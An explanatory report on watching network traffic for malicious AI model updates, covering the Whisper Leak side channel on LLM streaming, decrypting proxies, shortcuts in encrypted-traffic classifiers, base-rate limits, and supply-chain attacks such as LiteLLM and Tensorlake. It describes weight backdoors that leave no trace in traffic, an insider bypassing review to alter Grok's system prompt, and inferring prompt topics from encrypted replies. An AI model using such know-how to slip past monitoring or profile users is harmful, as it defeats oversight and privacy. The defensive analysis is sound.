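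The researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations using record sizes and the time between records. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

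The paper's measure, which is 100% for a perfect classifier, combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flagged). The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models in the paper's results table, although the figure in its text is 17. Sizes alone were usually enough. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Google's Gemini models, which send many tokens together, scored between 81.9% and 84.0%.

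McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They tested too few unrelated questions to establish this. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 11,716, or about 2.6 per 10,000. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms for each target conversation it found. Microsoft acknowledges in its blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) that these figures are projections and that real traffic could give different results. The main finding, that packet sizes and timing carry information about the topic, does not depend on these projections.

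The researchers began to notify providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI released fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. Some providers declined to act, and others had not replied by November. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", containing random text of varying length, to each piece of the reply. Azure copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". On Azure's GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk too small to matter in practice. Two other defences had similar effects on OpenAI's version of the model. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

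A detailed packet log from a model server is therefore sensitive even if nobody can decrypt it. A log collected to look for updates could also reveal what customers ask the model about.

### Decrypting the traffic

An operator who wants to read updates in transit can install a decrypting proxy between its servers and the internet. The operator first creates its own certificate authority and sets every server to trust it. When a server connects to models.example.com, the proxy intercepts the connection and opens a second one to the real repository. It checks the repository's certificate, then creates another for the same name and presents that to the server. The server accepts this certificate because it trusts the operator's authority. Data cross two TLS connections, and the proxy can read everything that passes between them.

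ECH can interfere with proxies that decrypt traffic, because they often use the readable server name to decide which connections to decrypt. Ristić describes a likely workaround in which a company uses control of its own DNS to remove the ECH keys from the answers, then decrypts the traffic with its own root certificate.

A decrypting proxy can read the request, so it can permit one version of one model, whereas a firewall with an allow-list can only permit a whole hub. The proxy can also read small changes, such as a new system prompt, if they pass through it. Most usefully, it can compute a file's digest and compare it with the published one. It can't finish the digest until the last byte arrives, which takes minutes for a 140 GB file. Meanwhile, it can pass on all but the final piece, so that the server never has the complete file if the check fails. If the file is downloaded in parallel,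 the proxy has to put the pieces back in order before computing the digest.

The proxy also collects passwords, access tokens and customers' data in one place. Anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to the bank's servers. The servers can no longer check the repository's certificate themselves, so if the proxy doesn't check certificates properly, every server behind it is exposed.

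Some clients accept only a fixed certificate or public key for a particular server, a practice known as pinning. Software updaters sometimes use it to guard against an attacker who has obtained a false certificate from a trusted authority. A pinned client cannot tell the bank's proxy from such an attacker, so it refuses to connect. The bank must then either do without the update or exempt that destination from decryption, which means it cannot inspect the contents of that traffic. Servers that require a certificate from the client cause a similar problem, because the proxy does not have the client's private key.

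An internal mirror avoids much of this because it downloads the file itself. It can check the repository's real certificate, read the file and compute its digest without impersonating anyone. However, it handles only the downloads that go through it, whereas a proxy can also read unexpected connections. Neither can read a file that an attacker encrypted separately before sending it, although the presence of such a file may be suspicious.

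Even when the bank can read an update, someone has to judge whether it is legitimate. A decrypted weight file typically starts with a short description of the model's layers, followed by billions of numbers. In fp16, which stores each number in two bytes, 1.0 and 1.001 differ by a single bit, and neither looks more suspicious. An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model may change millions of weights by amounts this small.

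A system prompt is easier to judge because people can read it. If a proxy had captured the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025, a reviewer could have read the new instruction straight away.

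## How well can classifiers tell malicious from benign encrypted traffic?

An operator that does not decrypt its traffic can still train a classifier to sort connections into categories, such as malicious and benign, using whatever encryption leaves visible. Researchers have reported accuracies of 97% and more for such classifiers. Since 2025, several teams have repeated the experiments under stricter conditions and found that much of this accuracy came from how the original researchers had collected and divided their data.

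### How the classifiers work

Older classifiers use features that people choose by hand. For each connection, a program calculates numbers such as the duration, the bytes sent in each direction and the typical gap between packets. A learning algorithm then looks for rules that separate labelled examples, meaning connections whose category the researchers already know. A decision tree is one such set of rules. It might check whether a machine received more than 1 GB and, if so, whether the connection lasted less than ten minutes, continuing until it reaches a category. A random forest trains many trees on random parts of the data and picks the category that most of them choose. Rezaei and Liu (2018) note in *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* that methods based on statistics or timing can handle both encrypted and unencrypted traffic.

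Choosing features takes expertise, and good features can go out of date when programs change. Rezaei and Liu therefore favoured deep learning, in which a neural network finds useful features itself. ET-BERT (2022) uses a language model's design and treats the bytes of a packet somewhat like words in a sentence. It first learns to fill in hidden bytes in unlabelled traffic (pre-training), then learns categories from labelled examples (fine-tuning). YaTC (2023) and NetMamba (2024) work similarly but hide larger blocks of bytes.

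ET-BERT's creators reported a macro-F1 of 97.5% for identifying which of 120 websites an encrypted connection belonged to, according to *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025). A classifier with precision *p* and recall *r* for one category has an F1 of 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) for that category. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

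Anomaly detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they need no malicious examples. The simplest version stores an average and a standard deviation for each feature. If a server's weekly downloads average 140 GB with a standard deviation of 2 GB, a download total of 155 GB in one week is 7.5 standard deviations above average. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each connection's features into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Because it is trained only on normal traffic, it tends to reconstruct unusual connections badly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

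This approach suits a model server, which does only a few things, and it can detect attacks nobody has seen before. But an unusual connection is often harmless. The detector would raise an alarm the first time the bank downloaded a larger model, or if a repository moved to a new content network. The operator can retrain the detector on recent traffic to stop such alarms, but if an intruder is already active, the detector will learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

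### Packets from the same connection

A fair test uses traffic that was not in the classifier's training data. For classifiers that label one packet at a time, researchers usually shuffled all the packets before splitting them into training and test sets, so packets from the same connection ended up in both.

Classification is much easier when packets from the same connection appear in both the training and test data. Each connection's sequence numbers start from a random value, so two packets with similar numbers probably belong to the same connection. A classifier can therefore match a test packet to a connection in the training data and repeat that connection's label, without learning anything about the website.

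Zhao and colleagues repeated the 120-website test with every connection kept whole, so that all its packets were in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy fell for all the models:

| Model | Packets shuffled | Connections kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |
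| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% |

Part of the fall may have come from trimming the training data, which the researchers also did for the stricter test so that each website had a similar number of packets. In a related test, ET-BERT did better without the trimming. A separate experiment isolated the effect of the numbering. The researchers left the packets shuffled, removed the sequence numbers and timestamps, and retrained ET-BERT, and its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 52.2%. Pre-training contributed almost nothing to the high score, since a version of ET-BERT that started from random weights still reached 97.1% on the shuffled packets.

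Pcap-Encoder, the researchers' own model, held up best, but it is the only one of the six that uses IP addresses. Older methods did even better with the same information. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached a macro-F1 of 82.0%, against 69.2% for Pcap-Encoder. Without the addresses, XGBoost fell to 41.3%, only slightly ahead of TrafficFormer's 38.9%. Much of the apparent skill at recognising websites therefore came from recognising their IP addresses, which an operator can look up in a flow record.

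The models did better when they could use several packets from each connection. In that test, with connections still kept whole, netFound reached 90.8% and YaTC 77.3%. Encrypted connections carry information about the website, but a single packet often holds little of it.

### Other shortcuts

Sequence numbers are an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in real use. If researchers record each malware family on a different computer, a classifier can score well by learning to recognise the computers.

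Wickramasinghe and colleagues looked for shortcuts by hiding parts of the traffic and retraining ET-BERT and YaTC each time. They first examined the standard datasets and found that most of the traffic was unencrypted, including 98.9% of sessions in ISCXVPN2016, a widely used collection of VPN and ordinary traffic, and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, a common malware benchmark. They therefore recorded a new dataset, CipherSpectrum, with 120,000 encrypted sessions from 40 websites, including 1,000 per website for each of TLS 1.3's three main encryption methods.

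The experiments used ten websites from CipherSpectrum and ten from CSTNET-TLS1.3, the dataset with 120 websites. With all the data visible, ET-BERT averaged 96% and YaTC 90%. After the researchers randomised the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports, ET-BERT averaged 51% and YaTC 62%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The researchers also tested whether ET-BERT and YaTC could find patterns in the encrypted data itself, as the models' creators had suggested they could. Given only encrypted data, ET-BERT scored 12% and YaTC 30%. The researchers then replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, so that only the length remained. ET-BERT still scored 12%, but YaTC rose to 39%, which means the original byte values had lowered its score.

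Classifiers can also use ports as a shortcut. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) found that on average 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol in the ISCX VPN data appeared with no other application. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a client normally picks a new source port for each connection and many combinations would be unique in any small dataset. These combinations mainly help a classifier that was trained on other packets from the same connection.

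Keeping connections whole still leaves the same computers in both the training and test sets. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put all connections started by each computer in the same set. On the ISCX VPN data, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. On USTC-TFC, both fell from about 99% to about 75%.

The bank would face this problem if it trained its own classifier. It has plenty of benign traffic from its own machines but probably few attacks, so it would have to take malicious examples from a public dataset. The classifier could then separate the two by learning which network each recording came from. It would do very well in testing but miss an attack on the bank's own network.

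### Labels that do not fit the connection

Even without shortcuts, a classifier is limited by the quality of its labels. Huang and Yang (2026), in *Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, traced the labels in 14 benchmark entries. In six of them, the creators had recorded a whole session, such as one run of a program, and given every connection in it the same label. Such a recording can also contain background traffic, so a routine check for operating-system updates in a malware recording could be labelled "malicious".

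Mistakes like this limit how well any classifier can score. Suppose 100 connections have identical features, but 60 are labelled A and 40 are labelled B. A classifier that uses only those features must treat all 100 alike, so it can get at most 60 right. Huang and Yang calculated this limit for whole datasets, using features that exclude addresses and server names. They expressed it as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. The limit was between 56% and 76% in the public benchmarks that label whole sessions, and at least 89% in those that label each connection separately.

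For USTC-TFC2016, the limit was about 76%. YaTC scored 99% on the same traffic when the same machines appeared in training and testing, so it must have used information beyond those features, quite possibly the unencrypted content.

CipherSpectrum has the same weakness. When a browser opens a website, it also contacts other companies' servers, and the dataset gives those connections the website's label. Huang and Yang relabelled 73,373 of them using evidence from each connection. Their measure of label conflict, which rises when identical-looking connections have different labels, fell from 0.42 to 0.017. Some of the errors that Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured on CipherSpectrum may therefore come from its labels rather than the classifiers.

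Some datasets avoid doubtful labels by keeping only connections that name their server, but this discards useful evidence. In Huang and Yang's own recordings, only a quarter of 85,732 connections named their server. When they added features describing what else happened in the same session, average accuracy per category rose from 44% to 65%. An operator could therefore examine the connections around a download as well as the download itself.

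### The case for the classifiers

Some tests exaggerate how much a classifier depends on a shortcut. If researchers train a model on packets with real addresses and erase the addresses only for the test, the test input is unlike anything in the training data. When Yu and colleagues did this on USTC-TFC, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 99.4% to 88.4%, but when they also erased the addresses in training, it was 99.5%. On the 120-website data, ET-BERT's score fell from 82.4% to 4.3% when the addresses were erased only in testing, and recovered only to 35.3% when they were erased in training too. This problem does not affect the main results of Wickramasinghe and colleagues, who retrained their models for every experiment.

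Removing every suspicious field can also throw away real evidence. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, propose checking each dataset separately. Their tool measures how much knowing a field reduces uncertainty about the label, then subtracts the reduction expected by chance. A person then decides whether the highest-scoring fields have a real connection to the category, because the score alone cannot show this. For example, a repository's address is a poor indicator of malware in general, but a useful one for a server that should contact only that repository.

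Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results under strict conditions in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*. They kept connections whole, hid addresses and ports, and gave their model, AlignTraffic, the first five packets of each connection. AlignTraffic reached a macro-F1 of 89.2% on the 120 websites, against 58.5% for the best tree-based method. In a separate test, they trained it on traffic from one region of China and used it in two cities elsewhere, where it scored 96.1% (Beijing) and 88.7% (Xi'an), slightly to moderately better than an existing commercial system. This second test is better evidence that a classifier can work on an unfamiliar network than any result on the older benchmarks.

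Liu and colleagues also found that, on the website data, AlignTraffic relied much more on the first packet's payload than on those of the other four. Shuffling the bytes in the first payload lowered its accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while shuffling those in the other four lowered it only to 89.0%. In this dataset, the first packet can contain the server's readable handshake message, the ServerHello. AlignTraffic did poorly when this information was missing. It scored 25.0% on single packets from the website data, compared with 63.7% for the tree-based methods, and 25.8% on traffic sent through Tor, a network that wraps connections in extra layers of encryption.

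The handshake helps to identify the server, but an operator checking updates already has most of this information. If an attacker replaces a file on the usual repository, the bank's server receives the same kind of handshake as before.

### Known malware and callbacks

Malware looks like the easier case. Zhao and colleagues' six models separated malicious from benign packets in USTC-TFC2016 with 97.6% to 100% accuracy, even with connections kept whole. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found that weakly encrypted malware traffic generated by similar code is recognisable from its bytes, whereas strongly encrypted website traffic is recognisable mainly from the sequence of packets.

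The high scores probably would not hold for new malware. USTC-TFC2016 contains only ten malicious programs, which researchers ran in controlled environments, and most of the dataset's traffic is unencrypted. Yu and colleagues found the 24-point fall on the same dataset when they separated the machines, although they tested sorting traffic into its various classes rather than just malicious and benign. These results suggest that classifiers can recognise malware families seen in training, especially if the malware encrypts its traffic badly.

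Callback traffic gives a detector more evidence. After infecting a machine, many malicious programs regularly contact a server that the attacker controls, to report back or collect instructions. Copies of the same program often have the same TLS client fingerprint, send messages of similar lengths and wait for similar intervals between connections. A program that connects once a minute makes 1,440 connections a day, so a detector can miss most of them and still find the pattern. But legitimate monitoring tools and update checkers also connect on a schedule, so regular timing alone is weak evidence.

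Callbacks could expose a malicious driver or a malicious version of the serving software, but only after the bank has installed it. A backdoor in a model's weights may produce no callbacks, because the weights are numbers that other software reads.

### False alarms

Attacks are rare, and this makes even a very accurate detector hard to use. Suppose that the bank's network carries 1,000,000 connections a day and that 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones. On an average day, it produces:

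- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 9.9 of about 1,010 alarms are real, which is just under 1%. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of connections that are malicious), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

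*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the formula, raising detection from 99% to 100% barely changes the result, because about 1,000 false alarms remain. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one benign connection in 100,000.

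Benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a classifier can meet this standard. In USTC-TFC2016, half of the 20 programs are malicious, whereas in the bank's traffic only one connection in 100,000 is. A classifier whose accuracy rounds to 100.0% could still be wrong on 0.05% of the test data. At that error rate, a million benign connections would produce 500 false alarms. On the bank's traffic, a program that labelled every connection benign would be 99.999% accurate but would detect no malicious connections.

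The bank can reduce false alarms by narrowing what it examines. For example, it might look only at large downloads to model servers. If that left 2,000 connections, including all 10 malicious ones, the same detector would raise about two false alarms a day, and more than 80% of its alarms would be real. But the bank would miss any attack that arrives another way, such as a changed system prompt.

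Large models are also slow. AlignTraffic took 63 milliseconds per sample in its creators' tests, so a single copy would need over 17 hours to process a million connections one at a time. A more practical approach would be to filter connections with simple rules first and run the large model only on the few that remain.

### When malicious and benign updates look the same

Better training data and larger models could reduce false alarms, but some attacks leave no sign in the traffic for a classifier to detect. For example, an attacker inside an AI laboratory could plant a backdoor in a model before its release without changing the file's length. If a bank's server then downloads the model from the usual repository at the usual time, the traffic need not differ from that of a clean release.

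The general argument is short. Let *M* be the joint distribution of the observable features in malicious updates, and *B* their joint distribution in benign ones. A classifier raises an alarm for some set of feature values, *A*. Its detection rate is the probability of *A* under *M*, and its false-alarm rate is the probability of *A* under *B*. Therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *D*,

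where *D* is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set. If the distributions are identical, *D* is zero, and a classifier that catches 99% of malicious updates also flags 99% of benign ones. An alarm then leaves the probability of an attack exactly where it was before. More training data cannot change this, and neither can a larger model.

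The condition requires that the features have the same joint distribution in both kinds of update, and that the classifier use nothing else that depends on whether the update is malicious. The distribution must be joint because features can look normal separately but not together. If the bank often downloads large files and often downloads at midnight, but never downloads large files at midnight, a large midnight download stands out. If the classifier also uses earlier and later connections, the condition must hold for those too. Individual downloads don't have to be identical, since two genuine downloads also differ a little in their timing.

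Many attacks differ from legitimate updates in ways that are visible despite encryption. A download from an unfamiliar server has a different address. Adding a program to a file changes its length, unless something else in the file shrinks to compensate. An intruder who fetches a model with their own tool may have a different client fingerprint, and an attacker who intercepts the connection may change the timing or the server's handshake. Malicious software that calls back makes later connections that a clean version would not. These differences make detection possible but not necessarily reliable, because harmless changes such as a new mirror can also produce them.

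An attacker who knows what the operator monitors can try to imitate normal traffic. An attacker who controls the usual repository hardly needs to, because the address, the handshake and much of the timing already match those of a normal download. If that attacker substitutes different weights of the same length, or an older release of the same size under the new name, the download can meet the condition.

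In practice, only some malicious updates will be distinguishable from benign ones. If half of them have exactly the same features as benign updates, a classifier that recognises all the rest will still detect only about 50% of malicious updates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The detector in the bank's example, with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms, is possible only if *D* is at least 0.989, which means that malicious and benign connections hardly overlap.

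The limit applies only to the features the classifier uses. A digest of the received file, for example, would still show that someone had replaced an approved file.

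## What have real attacks through update channels looked like on the network?

Attackers who take over an update channel usually deliver their update the way the publisher would, so the download looks ordinary. The malicious software then tends to contact the attackers, and those connections have often looked unusual. Most of the attacks described here follow this pattern. The earliest, on SolarWinds, is among the best documented. Most of the others targeted software that AI systems depend on.

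### SolarWinds, 2020

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. By September 2019, intruders had entered the company's systems. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They planted malware on the server that built Orion, and during a build the malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished software without noticing the change and offered it to customers as an ordinary update from late March 2020. Up to 18,000 organisations installed it.

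Customers could not have seen the attack coming from anything on their own networks, because the intruders were working inside SolarWinds. The download came from the usual place and carried a valid signature. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks, so an analyst who watched the server for a few days after the update would have found nothing new.

After the wait, the backdoor looked up a long name under an unfamiliar domain, avsvmcloud.com. Part of the name encoded the victim's own domain. The DNS answer determined whether the backdoor shut down, kept waiting or contacted another server. If the intruders were interested in the victim, the backdoor exchanged web messages with that server in the format of Orion's own usage reports. SolarWinds did not run the server, but the familiar format might have reassured someone reading the logs.

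In 2021 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall rule blocking all outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the backdoor. The agency had seen victims with such a rule who suffered no further intrusion.

In late 2020, staff at the security company FireEye noticed in a login record that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. They traced the intruder back to Orion, and the company published its findings on 13 December, about eight and a half months after the first backdoored release. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had already spotted an Orion server contacting an unknown machine in May 2020. The department called in outside investigators and SolarWinds looked for a flaw, but nobody traced the traffic to the update.

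### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

AI software depends on hundreds of packages that volunteers and small companies publish on open repositories. PyPI is the main repository for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. LiteLLM, one of the most popular AI packages on PyPI, lets an application send requests to many companies' language models through a single interface. A machine that runs LiteLLM therefore often holds passwords for several AI services.

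The attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run in their release pipelines. These pipelines are automated systems that test, build and publish new versions. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*, TeamPCP exploited a badly configured pipeline at Trivy and stole a token, a string of characters that a program uses as a password. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took several days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

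On 19 March, TeamPCP changed nearly all the version labels of the component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines, so that they pointed to malicious code. Akamai counts 76 of 77 labels, and BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76. A project that had requested the same version for months now received malicious code under that label. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline, and its maintainers believe the attackers obtained its credentials that way.

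At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Both versions searched the machine for passwords and keys. The second did so whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

A server that installed either version would have contacted PyPI in the normal way. The only advance sign was public and did not appear on any victim's network. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the packages contained code missing from LiteLLM's source code repository on GitHub. Anyone who compared the two would have found the difference.

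After installation, the malware encrypted what it had stolen and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's own sites use litellm.ai, so someone skimming a DNS log could easily have mistaken the false domain for a real one. A second domain imitated Checkmarx, a security company that TeamPCP had attacked the day before. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* advises operators to block encrypted connections to both domains and watch for new lookups of them. On the morning of the attack, before researchers knew these names, an operator would have needed a more general rule, such as an alert whenever a server looks up a domain for the first time.

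A programming mistake in the malware exposed the attack. When Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, installed the package, his computer froze. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, until the machine ran out of memory. Someone would probably have noticed the attack even without this mistake, although Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues otherwise. Three days later TeamPCP attacked another package, telnyx, apparently without crashing anyone's computer, and PyPI received the first report after an hour and 45 minutes.

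Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI's staff removed the packages. Integrity360 also places McMahon's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in that time. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 downloads a minute, or some 258,000 in 152 minutes, so nearly half of the LiteLLM downloads in that period contained malware. Most of these went to automated systems that requested the newest version. The other installations were pinned, meaning they specified an exact version in advance. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its version was also pinned.

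The telnyx attack left different traces. The telnyx package connects programs to an AI voice service. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) reports that its malware contacted a numerical IP address, so a DNS log would have had no entry for the connection, but a firewall would have recorded the unfamiliar address. The malware then fetched a valid audio file with the rest of its code hidden inside. PyPI removed telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

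### element-data, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, attackers released version 0.23.3 of element-data (some outlets call it elementary-data), a package developers use to watch for faults in machine-learning systems. Ars Technica's *Open source package with 1 million monthly downloads stole user credentials* (2026) describes how the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's workflow. Open projects let strangers propose changes to their code, and these proposals often start automated tests. The attackers submitted a proposal that made the project's pipeline run their script, which collected signing keys and access tokens.

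They used these to publish a package that Techzine calls virtually indistinguishable from the real one. The malicious package searched for cloud passwords, access tokens and similar secrets. The attackers also published it as a container image, so an operator who restricted PyPI downloads but fetched the newest image would still have received it.

The proposal reached the project's pipeline before the release, but that exchange did not pass through a customer's network. The download came from PyPI or Docker's registry as usual. An operator's best chance to detect the attack was probably when the stolen passwords left the machine. A server that monitors machine-learning systems connects to a fairly predictable set of destinations, so a large upload to a new one would have been worth checking.

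The malicious version remained available for about twelve hours, much longer than either LiteLLM release. According to Computertrends, a Czech magazine, it lasted that long because it closely resembled the genuine version. The developers told anyone who had installed it to assume that every password it could access had been stolen.

### Tensorlake, October 2026

Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Developers install its npm package on their own machines, where it runs outside those sandboxes. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), somebody added malicious files to the project's main source code under a maintainer's name at 01:20 UTC on 7 October. About a day later, the project's own pipeline published them in version 0.5.144.

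The malicious files were in a public repository for roughly a day before any customer could download them. Comparing the package with the source code would have exposed the malware in the March LiteLLM attack, but not in this one, because both contained it.

The npm download looked normal, and the malware ran during installation, before anyone used Tensorlake. It collected passwords and then read the address of its control server from a contract on Ethereum, a public blockchain. This let the attackers move to a new server without releasing another package, so a list of blocked domains would soon be out of date. The Ethereum lookup could be a clue, because few model servers or build machines need to read data from Ethereum.

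If the malware couldn't reach its control server, it uploaded the encrypted data to a public repository on GitHub. It also repeatedly checked with GitHub whether the victim's stolen token still worked. This traffic is harder to notice because developers' machines contact GitHub all day, though the regular checks might have stood out on a server that seldom used GitHub. Some versions of this malware damage the machine when the owner cancels the token. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) therefore recommends removing the malware before replacing passwords.

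The malware also left files in other projects it could reach, so that it would run again when somebody opened one of those projects in the coding tools Claude Code or VS Code. Suspicious connections could therefore come from a colleague's computer that had never installed Tensorlake. An investigator who searched only the machines in the npm download logs would miss that computer.

According to Mishcon de Reya, researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, which suggests that they were scanning new packages automatically. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026), a warning from a company that checks packages for malware, appeared at 02:54 UTC on 8 October. Tensorlake has about 12,000 downloads a week. At an even rate, that is about 13 downloads in 11 minutes, compared with nearly 19,000 for LiteLLM, so detection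 this fast could still leave many users of a very popular package exposed.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process by moving releases to a private repository, signing its container images and requiring an account tied to one laptop in its office to approve each release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers still published a malicious version on 21 October.

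On 27 May, an employee accidentally published a master key for an internal LiteLLM service. The company removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker used the key on 10 October to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. With this token, the attacker ran programs in the company's pipeline that stole tokens from two more engineers and sent them to webhook.site, a public service for receiving web requests.

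LiteLLM first said that the tokens had probably come from the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported on 22 October. The company corrected this a day later, when it had finished its investigation.

On the morning of 21 October, the attacker switched off the protections on LiteLLM's pipeline and redirected it from the real source repository, BerriAI/litellm, to one called Berri-AI/litellm. Earlier that week, to release fixes faster, the company had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM (2026) later acknowledged that its pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

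Eleven days before the release, the company's pipeline connected to webhook.site, which a release pipeline would hardly ever need. An alert on outgoing connections could have revealed the theft of the two tokens to the company while there was still time to cancel them. None of this traffic crossed a customer's network.

If one of the bank's build machines had installed the newest LiteLLM at 11:50 UTC that day, its DNS log would have shown the normal names for PyPI, and the connection would have had the right server, certificate and timing. The next time Python started, perhaps within seconds, the malware would have sent the machine's passwords to litellm.dev, another imitation of the project's domain. The web address contained the word "healthcheck", but encryption would have hidden that part from a network sensor. A second component repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for further instructions,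 but the file was empty when Socket's researchers looked at it on 21 October.

Some evidence appeared outside the victims' networks. Researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attackers start testing stolen Amazon passwords about four and a half hours after the theft, and check which AI models they could use at the victims' expense. An operator could have found these logins in its Amazon account records, even without a useful record of the original connection.

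Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after publication. PyPI removed the package at 13:23. This time the attack also affected the official container images, including the one labelled "latest", and LiteLLM finished correcting the image labels at 14:20. According to Socket, LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week. If the newest version had the same share of downloads as in March, people and automated systems installed roughly 100,000 copies from PyPI.

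The first report came much sooner than in March, but removal after the report took about as long, at 77 minutes compared with 72. For telnyx, removal took 117 minutes after the first report. In these three attacks, between 47% and 74% of the time the package was available came after someone had reported it.

### A hijacked update server: Notepad++, 2025

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. Its updater checks the project's website for a newer version, and the website returns the installer's address. In June 2025, attackers broke into the company that hosted the website. They changed the website's response for certain users only, so that the updater downloaded an installer from the attackers' server. Older versions of the updater did not properly check who had signed the installer, so they ran it.

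Network traffic gave the victims no warning before the attack. The updater's first request went to the right website, but the download came from a different server. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, advised companies to check whether the updater had contacted anything except the project's website and GitHub, where the genuine installers are stored. A tracer on the machine could show this directly, whereas a network sensor would have recorded only a download from an unfamiliar server.

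The attack was hard to reproduce because the attackers targeted only certain victims, and a researcher who requested the same update from another network would have received the genuine installer. Late in 2025, a user wrote on the project's forum that the updater had started an unknown program, which collected information about the machine and uploaded it to a file-sharing site. Don Ho, who develops Notepad++, tightened the updater's checks that winter and published an account of the attack in February 2026. The attackers had been able to redirect updates for up to six months, until 2 December.

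### A change from inside: Grok, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, adding an instruction about how Grok should answer on a political subject. xAI said this person had bypassed its code review, but did not say who they were or how they got the access they needed.

xAI has published no network records of the change. At most, they would show a short internal connection like that of any other prompt edit. The new prompt also had no need to contact anyone afterwards, so it produced no suspicious connections.

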